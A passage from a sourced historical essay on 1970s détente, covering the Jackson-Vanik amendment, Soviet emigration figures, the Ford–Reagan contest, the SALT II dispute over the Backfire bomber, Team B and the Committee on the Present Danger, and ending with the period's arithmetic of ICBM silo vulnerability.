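- charged more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents needed for it;
- imposed more than a nominal tax, fine or other charge on citizens because they wanted to leave.

The second and third conditions ruled out anything like the 1972 exit tax. A country that failed the test could not receive most-favoured-nation status or American government credits, credit guarantees or investment guarantees, and the president could not conclude a commercial agreement with it.

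The president could lift these penalties in two ways. He could report to Congress that the country now passed the test, and update that report twice a year. Or he could waive the test for a country that still failed it, but he had to tell Congress that the waiver would substantially promote freer emigration and that he had received assurances about the country's future practices. The first waiver could last 18 months. Under the terms Jackson described in October, both houses then had to approve a renewal, and after that the president could renew the waiver each year unless either house objected.

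The waiver gave Ford some flexibility but created a new problem for Moscow. To use it, Ford had to state publicly that he had Soviet assurances, and Gromyko had just denied giving any.

### The Soviet rejection and the Stevenson limit

The Soviet government replied on 10 January 1975 that it would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force. Kissinger announced the decision four days later in a news conference printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975). The Soviet government argued that the agreement had promised normal tariffs without conditions and that the new law interfered in Soviet domestic affairs. It also said it would repudiate any American statement that it had given assurances on emigration. The length of the waiver was also a problem, because the trade agreement was supposed to run for three years and Ford could guarantee normal tariffs for only 18 months.

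By then Congress had also cut what Moscow stood to gain. Adlai Stevenson III, a Democratic senator from Illinois, had amended separate legislation on the Export-Import Bank, the government agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. His amendment limited new credits for the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, when Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion. According to the historian Freedman's *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, it also barred credits for developing Soviet oil and gas because Stevenson was angry at Soviet support for the Arab oil embargo during the 1973 Middle East war.

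The president could not waive this limit. Even if Moscow had met all of Jackson's conditions, it would have been limited to an average of $75 million a year unless Congress voted for more.

Freedman argues that the credit limit led Moscow to repudiate the trade agreement. The Wende Museum chapter similarly argues that Jackson had offered a reward for freer emigration, and that Stevenson made the reward too small to be worth having. JTA's *Jackson* reports that Jackson also blamed the credit restrictions in January 1975, but he had an interest in defending his own amendment. Kissinger, who had no such motive, called the limit "undoubtedly an important factor".

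In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State*, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin (1974), describes a breakfast with Kissinger on the day Tass published Gromyko's letter. Kissinger began by complaining about the publication. Dobrynin replied that the credit bill left the Soviet Union worse off than in 1972, when it could borrow without special conditions. Kissinger claimed not to have known this, telephoned his deputy Brent Scowcroft to check, and shouted at him. Kissinger then called Ford and suggested threatening a veto, admitting that the administration had concentrated on Jackson's amendment and neglected the credit bill.

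Ford signed the credit bill anyway. Kissinger later explained that a veto would have cut off financing for American trade with the whole world and left Moscow with nothing instead of $300 million.

Moscow's objections to the emigration terms were nonetheless real. Gromyko protested almost two months before that breakfast, and the passages that Tass published did not mention credits. *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States* (Dobrynin, 1975) reports that Jackson sent an aide in January to suggest raising the limit to $1 billion. Kissinger doubted that this would satisfy Moscow if the rest of the legislation stayed as it was, and Dobrynin confirmed that it would not. The most likely explanation is the one Kissinger gave reporters, that Soviet leaders weighed everything they would gain from the trade relationship against the intrusion into their affairs. Stevenson removed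 most of that gain after Jackson had already made the terms politically harder to accept.

### What happened to emigration

Both sides in the debate over the amendment cite the number of Jews who left the Soviet Union. The 1972 figure in this table is the one Brezhnev read to the Politburo, and the 1990 and 1991 figures are Freedman's. The other entries are rounded figures and descriptions from Larry Haas Online.

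| Period | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1970 | about 8,000 in all | Before détente's main agreements |
| 1972 | 28,816 | Moscow summit in May, exit tax in August |
| 1973 | about 35,000 | Moscow suspends the tax; the House passes the amendment |
| 1974 | about 21,000 | Kissinger bargains with Jackson and Gromyko |
| 1975 | about 13,000 | The law takes effect and Moscow rejects its terms |
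| Late 1970s | rising | Moscow wants SALT II ratified |
| Early 1980s | almost none | Détente is over |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms |
| 1991 | 179,720 | The Soviet Union collapses |

Nixon and Kissinger had predicted the amendment would backfire because Moscow would let fewer people emigrate to show that Congress could not give it orders. In a speech in San Francisco, Kissinger charged that Congress had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration" and given away American economic leverage, since other industrial countries were now supplying the credit (JTA's *Kissinger*). He believed quiet diplomacy had been working. By his account, emigration had grown from 700 in 1969 to nearly 40,000 in 1972, and more than 100,000 people had left during Nixon's first term.

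Emigration grew quickly before the amendment, but Kissinger's numbers are too high. His figure for 1972 is over 10,000 above Brezhnev's, and his total for Nixon's first term is even harder to believe. If about 8,000 people left between 1965 and 1970 and 40,000 left in 1972, his total would require more than 50,000 to have left in 1971, which would mean that emigration fell in 1972.

The timing of the fall also weakens the claim that the law backfired. Emigration dropped by about 14,000 in 1974, before the bill became law, and by about another 8,000 in 1975. Soviet leaders may already have been reacting to the bill in 1974, but the prospect of soon getting normal tariffs should have encouraged them to let more people leave.

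Another reason to be careful with the 1975 figure is that, according to Dobrynin, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised him on 15 January that Moscow should not increase emigration for the time being. They thought an increase would encourage opponents of détente, while a steady level would help the White House persuade Congress that trade and emigration were separate matters. This is only Dobrynin's account, and nothing shows that Moscow acted on the advice. If his account is accurate, Kissinger asked Moscow not to raise emigration and later blamed Congress for its decline.

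The case that the amendment worked in the long run depends on emigration in later years. Freedman points out that emigration rose sharply when Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from Washington, in 1978–1979 and again in 1989–1991. In his view, Soviet leaders knew from the law what they had to do to get those benefits. But in the late 1970s they also wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and letting Jews leave was a way to please senators whether or not the Trade Act required it. Gorbachev was later loosening controls across Soviet life, so it is hard to attribute the departures of 1990 to the amendment.

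The historian Geoffrey Levin, whose work Binyamini cites, argues that the amendment had little effect of its own and that emigration followed the state of U.S.–Soviet relations. The figures fit this explanation best. The law stayed in force from 1975 to 1991 while emigration rose, almost stopped and then reached record levels, so it cannot alone account for the changes. It may still have mattered at particular moments, by giving a Soviet leader who already wanted better relations a reason to allow more emigration.

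The best evidence for the amendment's defenders comes from before it became law. In March 1973 Brezhnev cited Jackson's amendment by name and told his colleagues to stop collecting the exit tax. The concession was small, since few emigrants paid the tax, but it came within days, and the minutes show that he made it in response to the amendment, while he still had a trade agreement to save. By 1975 the agreement offered him much less, and he had little reason to make the larger concessions Jackson wanted.

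### The defenders' answer

Perle did not think annual emigration figures were the right test. At a 2010 conference described in the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations* (2010), he called the amendment "arguably the most important piece of legislation" of the twentieth century. He said it had shown millions of Soviet citizens, Jewish or not, that people in the West were willing to support them. Ludmila Alexeeva, who helped found a leading Russian human rights group in 1976, also praised the law and argued that freedom to emigrate affected every other right.

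Natan Sharansky, a refusenik who spent years in Soviet prisons, made a more specific argument in 2004. He thought the amendment left Soviet leaders with two bad choices. Each person they let go made those who stayed less afraid, and each person they held back lost them some of the benefits of cooperation with the West. On this view, the amendment worked even in years when few people could leave, because the Soviet Union now visibly lost something by repressing people.

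Jewish activists inside the Soviet Union kept supporting the amendment at considerable personal risk, even after Moscow rejected the trade terms, which answers the charge that Jackson was using them against their will. How far the law weakened the Soviet state remains unsettled. Discussing Sharansky's broader explanation for the Soviet collapse, Belyakov (2010) notes in *The Problems of Dissent and Jewish Emigration in Soviet-US Détente* that it is very difficult to measure how much the dissidents worried the party leadership.

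### The restriction after the Soviet Union

The law continued to apply to Russia after the Soviet Union ended in 1991, which gave legislators leverage over relations with Moscow even though Russians could now emigrate freely. Several Central and East European countries "graduated" from it, but in 2010 Russia was still subject to an annual review. Blake Marshall, a business consultant at the Wilson Center conference, said that some people had tried over the years to extend the law to other human rights problems because Congress had so few tools to address them.

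Sam Kliger of the American Jewish Committee, a former refusenik, told the conference that it was time to release Russia from the amendment. Perle wanted the president to certify that Russia complied and to leave the law unchanged, since repeal would look like approval of a poor human rights record. Mark Talisman, who had drafted the amendment with Perle while working for Vanik, feared that Congress would never pass such a law again.

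After Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, American exporters could not count on Russia's lower tariffs while the United States kept conditions on normal trade with it. On 14 December 2012, almost 38 years after Ford signed the Trade Act, Barack Obama therefore signed a law that lifted the restriction for Russia and Moldova. Congress included the Magnitsky Act in the law, naming it after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of fraud. The act imposed visa bans and asset freezes on individual Russians whom Washington held responsible for human rights abuses, without changing tariffs on Russian goods.

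## Ford, Reagan and the word "détente", 1974–1976

Ford inherited détente from Nixon in August 1974, when its most effective opponent was still Jackson, a Democrat. By early 1976 Ford was fighting for the Republican nomination against Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California, who told the party's voters that détente had become a policy of retreat.

### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev met near the Soviet port of Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of SALT II. Each country could have 2,400 launchers, and 1,320 of them could carry MIRVs, according to EBSCO's *SALT II Is Signed*. The 2,400 included ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. The limits were equal for both countries, as Jackson's 1972 amendment had seemed to require.

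Jackson and other critics were not satisfied. The ceilings did not limit throw-weight, an omission Jackson had already criticized in SALT I. He also wanted real reductions, and a combined limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers would cut Soviet forces only slightly, since SALT I had listed 2,358 Soviet missile launchers alone.

The longest argument was about a new Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a study by Croker, an American air force colonel, covers its history. The published statement from Vladivostok did not mention bombers. Kissinger told reporters right afterwards that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber, and Jackson soon demanded that it count. American intelligence agencies agreed that its main targets were in Europe and at sea, and that it might barely be able to reach the United States without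 refuelling. Later studies found that it could do so only on a one-way, high-altitude flight.

Counting the Backfire would have forced Moscow to scrap other launchers to stay under the ceiling. U. Alexis Johnson, the chief American negotiator, therefore thought the demand was hopeless and would wreck the accord. The Pentagon answered that a plane able to drop nuclear bombs on American cities should count, whatever its usual mission. The American delegation included the Backfire in its draft treaty in March 1975, but the Soviets left it out of theirs.

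The United States also had a new weapon that the ceilings did not cover, the long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. Moscow wanted to limit it, and the Pentagon wanted no limits on it. From then on, the negotiators dealt with the two weapons together.

### Solzhenitsyn, Helsinki and Angola

Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist who had exposed the Soviet labour camps, spoke to the AFL-CIO in Washington on 30 June 1975. Ford at first refused to meet him, to avoid offending Moscow just before a European summit. Solzhenitsyn was admired across the coalition behind Jackson's trade amendment. The State Department's historians cite Ford's refusal as an example of how détente had become a domestic fight.

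At the Helsinki summit, Ford signed the Final Act, a declaration in which 35 states accepted that nobody should change Europe's borders by force. In exchange, Moscow promised more respect for human rights and a freer flow of people and ideas. Many Republicans had spent decades condemning the Yalta conference of 1945 for abandoning Eastern Europe, and now a Republican president seemed to have approved the result. Some critics likened the Final Act to the Munich agreement with Hitler, according to President Profiles' *Gerald R Ford Foreign affairs*. Brenes (2014), in *Making Foreign Policy at the Grassroots*, cites letters of protest from Americans of East European descent, and even the newspaper in Ford's home town of Grand Rapids reported opposition to the signing.

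Ford had a reasonable defence for signing the Helsinki Final Act. He had said a week earlier that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, and the text allowed peaceful border changes. Its human rights promises later proved useful to Soviet dissidents, including Ludmila Alexeeva's group. But in the summer of 1975 they were only promises, and the Soviet government had just backed out of its understanding with Jackson on emigration.

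Angola, which was gaining independence from Portugal, tested linkage more directly. Moscow and Cuba backed one side in its civil war, and the United States secretly supported two rival movements. In a Detroit speech on 24 November, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger warned that continued Soviet intervention "must inevitably threaten other relationships". On 19 December the Senate adopted an amendment by John Tunney, a California Democrat, to end the covert American aid, and the House followed in January. Ford asked how the United States could let the Soviet Union "operate with impunity" so far from home.

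In *Interview for an NBC News Program on American Foreign Policy* (1976), Ford said that a president had to convince the public that his foreign policy served American interests. He had not convinced them on Angola. Democrats in Congress had taken away his means of resisting Moscow there, and Reagan blamed him for failing to resist. Kissinger also flew to Moscow in January to negotiate over SALT, so it was fair to question whether the intervention in Angola had threatened relations with the Soviet Union.

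### Schlesinger's dismissal

On 2 November 1975, in the middle of the Angolan crisis, Ford dismissed his secretary of defence, James Schlesinger. Schlesinger wanted larger military budgets and distrusted Kissinger's handling of SALT, and Ford also found him difficult to work with. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's chief of staff, took over the Pentagon. Ford also replaced Kissinger as national security adviser with Scowcroft, but conservatives cared more that a hawk had gone and that Kissinger was still secretary of state.

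Replacing Schlesinger with Rumsfeld did not give Ford a more cooperative Pentagon, if that was what he wanted. Schlesinger had once questioned experts on the Backfire for seven hours and, according to Croker, could not talk them out of the view that it was a heavy bomber. Rumsfeld also held that it was a heavy bomber.

By late 1975, Americans saw Ford as more willing than they were to reach agreements with Moscow. In a survey cited by Brenes, where 1 meant most willing and 7 meant absolutely opposed, they put themselves at 3.9, Congress at 3.3 and Ford at 2.9. The public was not in revolt against negotiation, but the gap left room for a challenger who promised to bargain harder.

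### Ford drops the word

On 1 March 1976, eight days before the Florida primary, Ford told an interviewer that he would no longer use the word "détente". He preferred the phrase "peace through strength". Newspaper editorial writers had been arguing about what "détente" meant and whether the policy benefited only one side (Hirschfeld 2012).

His press secretary, Ron Nessen, spent much of the next day's briefing on it. In the White House's *News Conference #450* (1976), he told reporters that "the policy remains unchanged" and that primary politics had nothing to do with the decision. He cited a Harris poll from December in which 62 per cent of Americans favoured seeking areas of agreement with Russia and China. Other polls, he said, found less support when they used the word "détente". A reporter asked how many of the 62 per cent were Republicans, whose votes Ford needed in the primaries,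 and Nessen did not know.

Nessen was right that Ford's doubts were old. Ford had called the word confusing in a speech to the American Legion on 19 August 1975, and in November he told a television interviewer that he was not sure it was the best word. But the August speech came less than three weeks after Helsinki, and on the same day the *New York Times* carried Reagan's criticism of American policy over the fall of Vietnam, so politics was probably part of the reason for Ford's doubts from the start. Giving up the word did him little good, because Reagan could now say that Washington was "dropping the word 'detente' but keeping the policy".

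### What happened to the SALT talks

Ford's SALT policy did change that winter. *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Options* (Scowcroft, 1976), dated 8 January, listed the Backfire and cruise missiles as the main issues left and set out four options for Ford. Croker describes the two offers Kissinger then took to Moscow. The first would exempt the 120 Backfires already built but count later ones toward the 2,400 limit, along with the planes, ships and submarines that carried cruise missiles. The second would let Moscow have up to 275 Backfires until 1982 if the United States could put long-range cruise missiles on a limited number of ships. Brezhnev still insisted that the Backfire was not a strategic bomber, and Kissinger came home without an agreement.

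The two sides were closer than this sounds, but Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were objecting more and more. State Department and arms control agency officials had long thought the Backfire was not worth losing a treaty over. Ford tried to satisfy everyone with a plan to settle the rest of SALT II first and put the two disputed weapons in a separate three-year package that would freeze Backfire production.

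Kissinger wanted a treaty but disliked this plan. On 16 February, he told Ford that it was "so much worse" than an earlier option and that they should suspend SALT until after the elections if it failed, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976). Brezhnev also had politics to consider. TIME's *East-West* noted that a Soviet party congress would open on 24 February, the day of the New Hampshire primary. Brezhnev rejected the plan in a letter on 17 March and proposed returning to the Soviet position of January. The next day, Kissinger told Ford that there was "nothing" in the letter, though Ford liked a Soviet idea for reductions, according to White House notes of the meeting.

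Ford let the talks wait. Croker attributes this to Ford's growing concern about Reagan, and EBSCO also blames the campaign. The dates complicate this explanation a little, because the Pentagon objected before Reagan had won a primary, and Brezhnev's letter arrived six days before Reagan's first win. Reagan probably mattered most after that. Ford could still have returned to something like the January terms, but he would have had to overrule Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs while Reagan was accusing him of weakness.

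In his memoirs, Ford recalled that Brezhnev "wouldn't budge" and that American defence officials kept their doubts. The treaty that Carter signed in 1979 lowered the ceiling only from 2,400 to 2,250. Three more years of bargaining gained the United States very little, at least on the Backfire. Brezhnev agreed in 1979 that the Soviet Union would build 30 Backfires a year. At that rate, the 120 that existed in January 1976 would grow to 300 in six years, slightly more than the 275 Kissinger had offered to allow.

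Ford thought he was still pursuing the policy. In October he told Gromyko that he wanted the goals set at Vladivostok and Helsinki to continue "as long as I am in office", according to a White House record.

### North Carolina and Reagan's charges

Reagan had lost every primary before North Carolina voted on 23 March 1976. He won there with about 52 per cent of the vote, and his campaign bought half an hour of television time for 31 March. Vaquer (2022), who was a Reagan delegate in 1976, credits the victory and the broadcast with reviving the campaign.

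Reagan did not turn to national security until page 13 of the 19-page *Text of Governor Ronald Reagan's Nationwide Television Address* (1976), but he called it the problem "which must be solved or everything else is meaningless". He said that Ford had abandoned Angola, refused to invite Solzhenitsyn and put a "stamp of approval" on Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, and that Schlesinger had lost his job for telling the truth. He also quoted Kissinger as saying that his task was to negotiate "the most acceptable second-best position available". Reagan did not rule out negotiation, but he said that peace required American military superiority. In 1987 he signed a nuclear treaty with Moscow.

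Ford's staff wrote a point-by-point rebuttal the next day, calling the Kissinger quotation a fabrication. Reagan had warned that the United States was now "Number Two", with an army half the size of the Soviet one and fewer, smaller missiles. The staff replied that about half the Soviet army was on the Chinese border, and that the United States had more than twice as many missile warheads and three times as many strategic bombers. Both sets of figures could be true because they counted different things, as Jackson's and Kissinger's had in 1972, but Reagan's were easier to follow. The White House had also weakened its case by telling Congress that the trend in military spending was dangerous. Outside hawks soon made a similar argument in an official review of intelligence on Soviet forces.

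### The Panama Canal and the economy

Détente was only one of Reagan's issues. He also opposed Ford's negotiations to hand the Panama Canal over to Panama. In the most memorable line of his campaign, he said the United States had bought and paid for the canal, and "we built it and we intend to keep it". David Keene, who worked for Reagan in Florida, thought the canal appealed to Republicans because it seemed simple when the rest of the world was frustratingly complicated.

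The canal issue cannot explain everything, though. Reagan was attacking Ford over the canal talks by the end of February, according to a *New York Times* headline listed in the notes to The Rumsfeld Papers' *Hold the SALT*, and he still lost Florida and Illinois in March. The issue also fitted his argument about détente, that Ford and Kissinger gave things away to communists and their friends. Pfeffer's *The Drill* lists détente among the frustrations that produced the "New Right", the conservative movement that fought the canal treaties in 1977 and 1978.

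The economy mattered more to most voters. These polls for Reagan's campaign come from Brenes:

| State and date | Economy most important | Foreign policy most important |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, December 1975 | 38% | 7% |
| New Hampshire, January 1976 | 41% | 13% |
| California, late May 1976 | 18% | 14% |

The California poll listed "less government control" separately, at 16 per cent, so its economic figure is not fully comparable with the others. Even so, foreign policy had nearly caught up with the economy as an issue. The economy was recovering, which weakened Reagan's case against Ford's management of it, and Reagan was talking more about the Soviet Union. Both candidates were fiscal conservatives, so even voters who put the economy first may have chosen between them on foreign policy.

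Brenes also stresses how much the later primary states depended on military spending. Reagan took 62 per cent of the vote in three of the counties around Fort Bragg, a large army base in North Carolina. But he lost a fourth, Moore, and his share across all four was about 55 per cent, not much better than he did statewide. In Texas, which he won in a landslide on 1 May, he was helped by Democrats and independents, who could vote in the Republican primary. Détente probably gave Reagan a way to attack a sitting president of his own party once the economy had improved, and the canal made the attack easy to understand.

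### The convention in Kansas City

Neither Ford nor Reagan had secured the nomination when Republicans met in August 1976. Reagan's strategist, John Sears, proposed adding a statement on morality in foreign policy to the platform and carefully avoided linking it to Kissinger, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *GOP Draft Platform Calls on USSR to Implement UN Helsinki Measures*.

Nearly everyone understood whom the plank was criticizing. Printed in the Republican Party's *1976 Republican Platform* (1976), it praised Solzhenitsyn, rejected secret agreements and said that deals like Helsinki must not take away the hope of freedom. It also used the word "détente", which Ford had given up, warning that "in pursuing detente we must not grant unilateral favors". Reagan's supporters had made the party's endorsement of détente conditional but had not removed it.

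According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Psychological Harpooning of Kissinger*, Ford's side accepted the plank rather than fight it, to avoid more hostility from Reagan's supporters. The delegates approved it by voice vote. *Republican Party Platform*, a commentary on the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, treats the plank as a repudiation of the central elements of Kissinger's policy.

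Ford then won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070. If 59 delegates had switched, Reagan would have beaten him. Ford lost to Carter in November, leaving the unfinished treaty to a Democrat who would need Republican votes to get it through the Senate.

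## Team B, the Committee on the Present Danger and the case for Soviet superiority, 1976–1978

Senators deciding on an arms treaty could not inspect Soviet missiles themselves, so they depended on the intelligence agencies. Each year the agencies gave the president a joint forecast of Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. In 1976 a group of hawks got the chance to challenge that forecast using the agencies' own secret data. Several of them then joined a private committee that had been making the same case in public for two and a half years by the time Carter had a treaty to present to the Senate.

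### An outside panel at the CIA

The idea for Team B came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller. Its members thought the intelligence estimates had understated Soviet progress. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman asked Ford in August 1975 to order a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would draw their own conclusions from the same data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put this off with the unanimous backing of the agency chiefs. The board asked again in April 1976, and George Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

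The government's analysts became Team A. Bush and the board set up three B teams, two of them on technical questions. The third dealt with Soviet objectives and is usually what people mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. He told The Harvard Crimson, in *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals*, that he and Bush had chosen people who knew about weapons and politics. According to the Senate committee, members of the advisory board were also active in choosing them. The panel included Van Cleave, who had testified at Jackson's SALT I hearings, and its advisers included Nitze and Wolfowitz.

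The panel's leaning was explicit. In its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team wrote that its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed and, if so, to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. The organisers had deliberately picked people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They gave the team twelve weeks, which its members admitted was too short.

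### How the team inferred Soviet aims

Satellites and listening posts could show what the Soviet Union had built but not why. Team B thought the analysts filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans. American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and missiles as a way to deter it, and would gladly have spent the money on something else. The team saw no evidence that Soviet leaders felt the same. It wanted the estimates to give more weight to "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military writing, the history of Russian expansion and the way the Communist Party ruled.

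Soviet military writers discussed nuclear war as something a country could fight and win, and Team B believed they meant it. It argued that communist rulers could not tell their own officials things very different from what they meant, because officials treated such statements as orders. Soviet construction seemed to confirm the doctrine. The United States had identified over 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack, and Moscow was spending the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year on civil defence. The team concluded that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to win a nuclear war and saw détente and SALT as ways to compete with the United States. It thought the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

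But a government afraid of being attacked would also build shelters and harden its command posts. The section on submarines has a worse problem, because Team B would apparently have taken either the presence or the absence of evidence as support for its view. Moscow had spent heavily on ways to find American submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

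Team B could point to real mistakes in American intelligence estimates. In the mid-1960s the estimates predicted that Moscow would not try to match the American missile force, but the Soviets then built a larger one. The intelligence agencies had also just learned that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was twice what they had thought.

### Leaks, critics and defenders

Details of the exercise leaked, most prominently to the *New York Times* in December 1976, after Ford had lost the election. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The committee accepted that outside review was legitimate and praised the technical panels, but found that the membership of the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the result. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to argue with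 famous and articulate opponents. Gary Hart, a Democratic senator from Colorado, went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

Two other members of the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, thought a one-sided panel was reasonable when the purpose was to find out why the official side had been wrong. He noted that a similar exercise in 1962 might have called on people who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, objected that the committee was grading the two teams while declining to judge which was right, even though accuracy is what makes an estimate good.

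Pipes (1986) made his own defence ten years later, in *Team B*. He wrote that American scientists had persuaded themselves that deterrence was the only rational use of nuclear weapons and that Soviet leaders must see this too. In his account, they had learned this from friendly Soviet colleagues at conferences and had not read the Soviet military journals, which were strictly censored and so carried official views.

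### What the Soviet records show

Wallop's question became easier to answer after the Cold War. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Soviet party leadership on the defence industry. The table compares Podvig's figures with American estimates. It gives accuracy as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land.

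| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs | 470 m before Team B, about 400 m after | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved versions tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Hardness of missile silos, in pounds per square inch | 5,000, and for some 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 at most |
| ICBM warheads | about 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned for the 1980s |

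Most of these estimates were the agencies' own, so the records do not show that Team A was right either. Even Team A's original figure overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. But Team B had pushed the agencies in the wrong direction. Team B also expected "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. Its report counted just over 20 at operational bases in late 1976. Adding 30 a year, the rate Brezhnev accepted in 1979, would have brought that force to only about 240 by early 1984.

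Podvig found that Soviet planners had decided around 1970 to build missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have made their missiles far more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with preparing a first strike. He attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry, though he does not call it benign.

Former Soviet officials said much the same in interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. A 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Official ideology held that the country could survive one, but nobody in the leadership believed it. Team B had therefore read the published doctrine correctly but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders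 believed it. Retired officers have reasons to describe themselves as peaceful, and Podvig thought such testimony needed checking against documents, but the documents he found support it.

### The Committee on the Present Danger

The Committee on the Present Danger announced itself in November 1976, days after Carter's election. It took its name from a group formed in 1950 to support NSC-68, a secret plan for rearmament that Nitze had largely written. Nitze and Eugene Rostow helped found the new committee, and Pipes joined it. Its co-chairmen included Lane Kirkland, a leader of the AFL-CIO, and David Packard, a Republican businessman who had been Nixon's deputy secretary of defence. Many of the Democrats also belonged to the Coalition for a Democratic Majority. The committee turned down money from arms manufacturers, which made it harder to dismiss as a lobby for them.

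The Committee on the Present Danger worked mostly through pamphlets, newspaper articles, speeches and testimony. Nitze was its great asset. He had served presidents of both parties, had helped negotiate SALT I and still held security clearances for contract work with the CIA and the Pentagon, so officials could not easily tell the public that he lacked the facts. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes White House fears that he would attack Carter in print and that Republicans would then quote him as proof that Carter had abandoned Harry Truman's tradition. Other groups reached larger audiences. Television stations showed the American Security Council's film *The SALT Syndrome* over 500 times, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting.

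Carter invited the committee's leaders to the White House on 4 August 1977. He complained in his diary of an "unpleasant meeting" at which his guests hinted that the country was close to disaster and that he and Ford had betrayed its interests. Later that month Nitze argued with Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, about whether a war that killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans differed in any useful way from one with the numbers reversed. Nitze thought it did, but Brown replied that both were catastrophes and that nobody could estimate the deaths that closely.

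Personal grievance played some part in this. Nitze had backed Carter after Jackson's campaign for the 1976 nomination failed, and hoped for a senior post. At a meeting in Carter's home town that July, he told Carter that most of the other advisers there were wrong about the nuclear balance, and Carter later refused to appoint him. *The Nitze Scenario* attributes some of his attacks to spite. But he had already published his argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, before the snub.

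### The arithmetic of the "window of vulnerability"

Nitze feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos using only part of its own force. The United States planned new missiles, but they would not be ready until the mid-to-late 1980s. Hawks called the years in between the "window of vulnerability".

The United States had 1,054 ICBM silos. The Soviet Union was replacing its heavy missiles with the SS-18, and SALT II would let it keep 308 of them with up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads in total. Aiming two warheads at every silo would take 2,108 warheads, or 211 missiles, leaving Moscow with 97 heavy missiles and nearly 1,100 lighter ICBMs. Podvig's figures for the mid-1980s show 278 heavy missiles with ten warheads and 30 with a single very large one, which makes little difference to this calculation.

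Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close the explosion has to be. It is longer for a more powerful warhead and shorter for a stronger silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the measure of accuracy used in the table above. If a warhead works, its chance of destroying the silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^(LR² / CEP²)

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target if its CEP equals the lethal radius, and a 94 per cent chance if its CEP is half the lethal radius. A difference of a hundred metres in accuracy therefore mattered a great deal to both sides of the argument.

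If P is 80 per cent and 80 per cent of the warheads arrive and explode as planned, one warhead has a 64 per cent chance of destroying its silo (0.8 × 0.8), and the silo has a 36 per cent chance of surviving. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, the silo survives both about 13 per cent of the time (0.36 × 0.36), which leaves 137 of the 1,054 silos. These numbers are illustrative, but the result is close to a claim from the period that Podvig quotes, that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of the American force.

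The answer depends heavily on missile accuracy. If the lethal radius is about 380 metres, P is 80 per cent with a CEP of 250 metres, the middle of the American estimate for the improved Soviet missiles. With the same radius and a CEP of 400 metres, roughly what Soviet tests showed, P drops to 47 per cent and about 414 silos survive, three times as many as with a CEP of 250 metres. Podvig's own model, which uses somewhat different assumptions, suggests that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

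### What the calculation leaves out

The sum covers only ICBMs. The United States also had many warheads on submarines, which the Soviet Union could not reliably find at sea, and bombers that could take off on warning. American intelligence judged in 1980 that these forces alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy, measured by value.

It also assumes that the American missiles would still be in their silos when the Soviet missiles arrived. A Soviet ICBM took about half an hour to arrive, and a president could order a launch in that time. Relying on such a launch would be a terrible policy, because a false alarm could start a war, but a Soviet planner could not rule it out.

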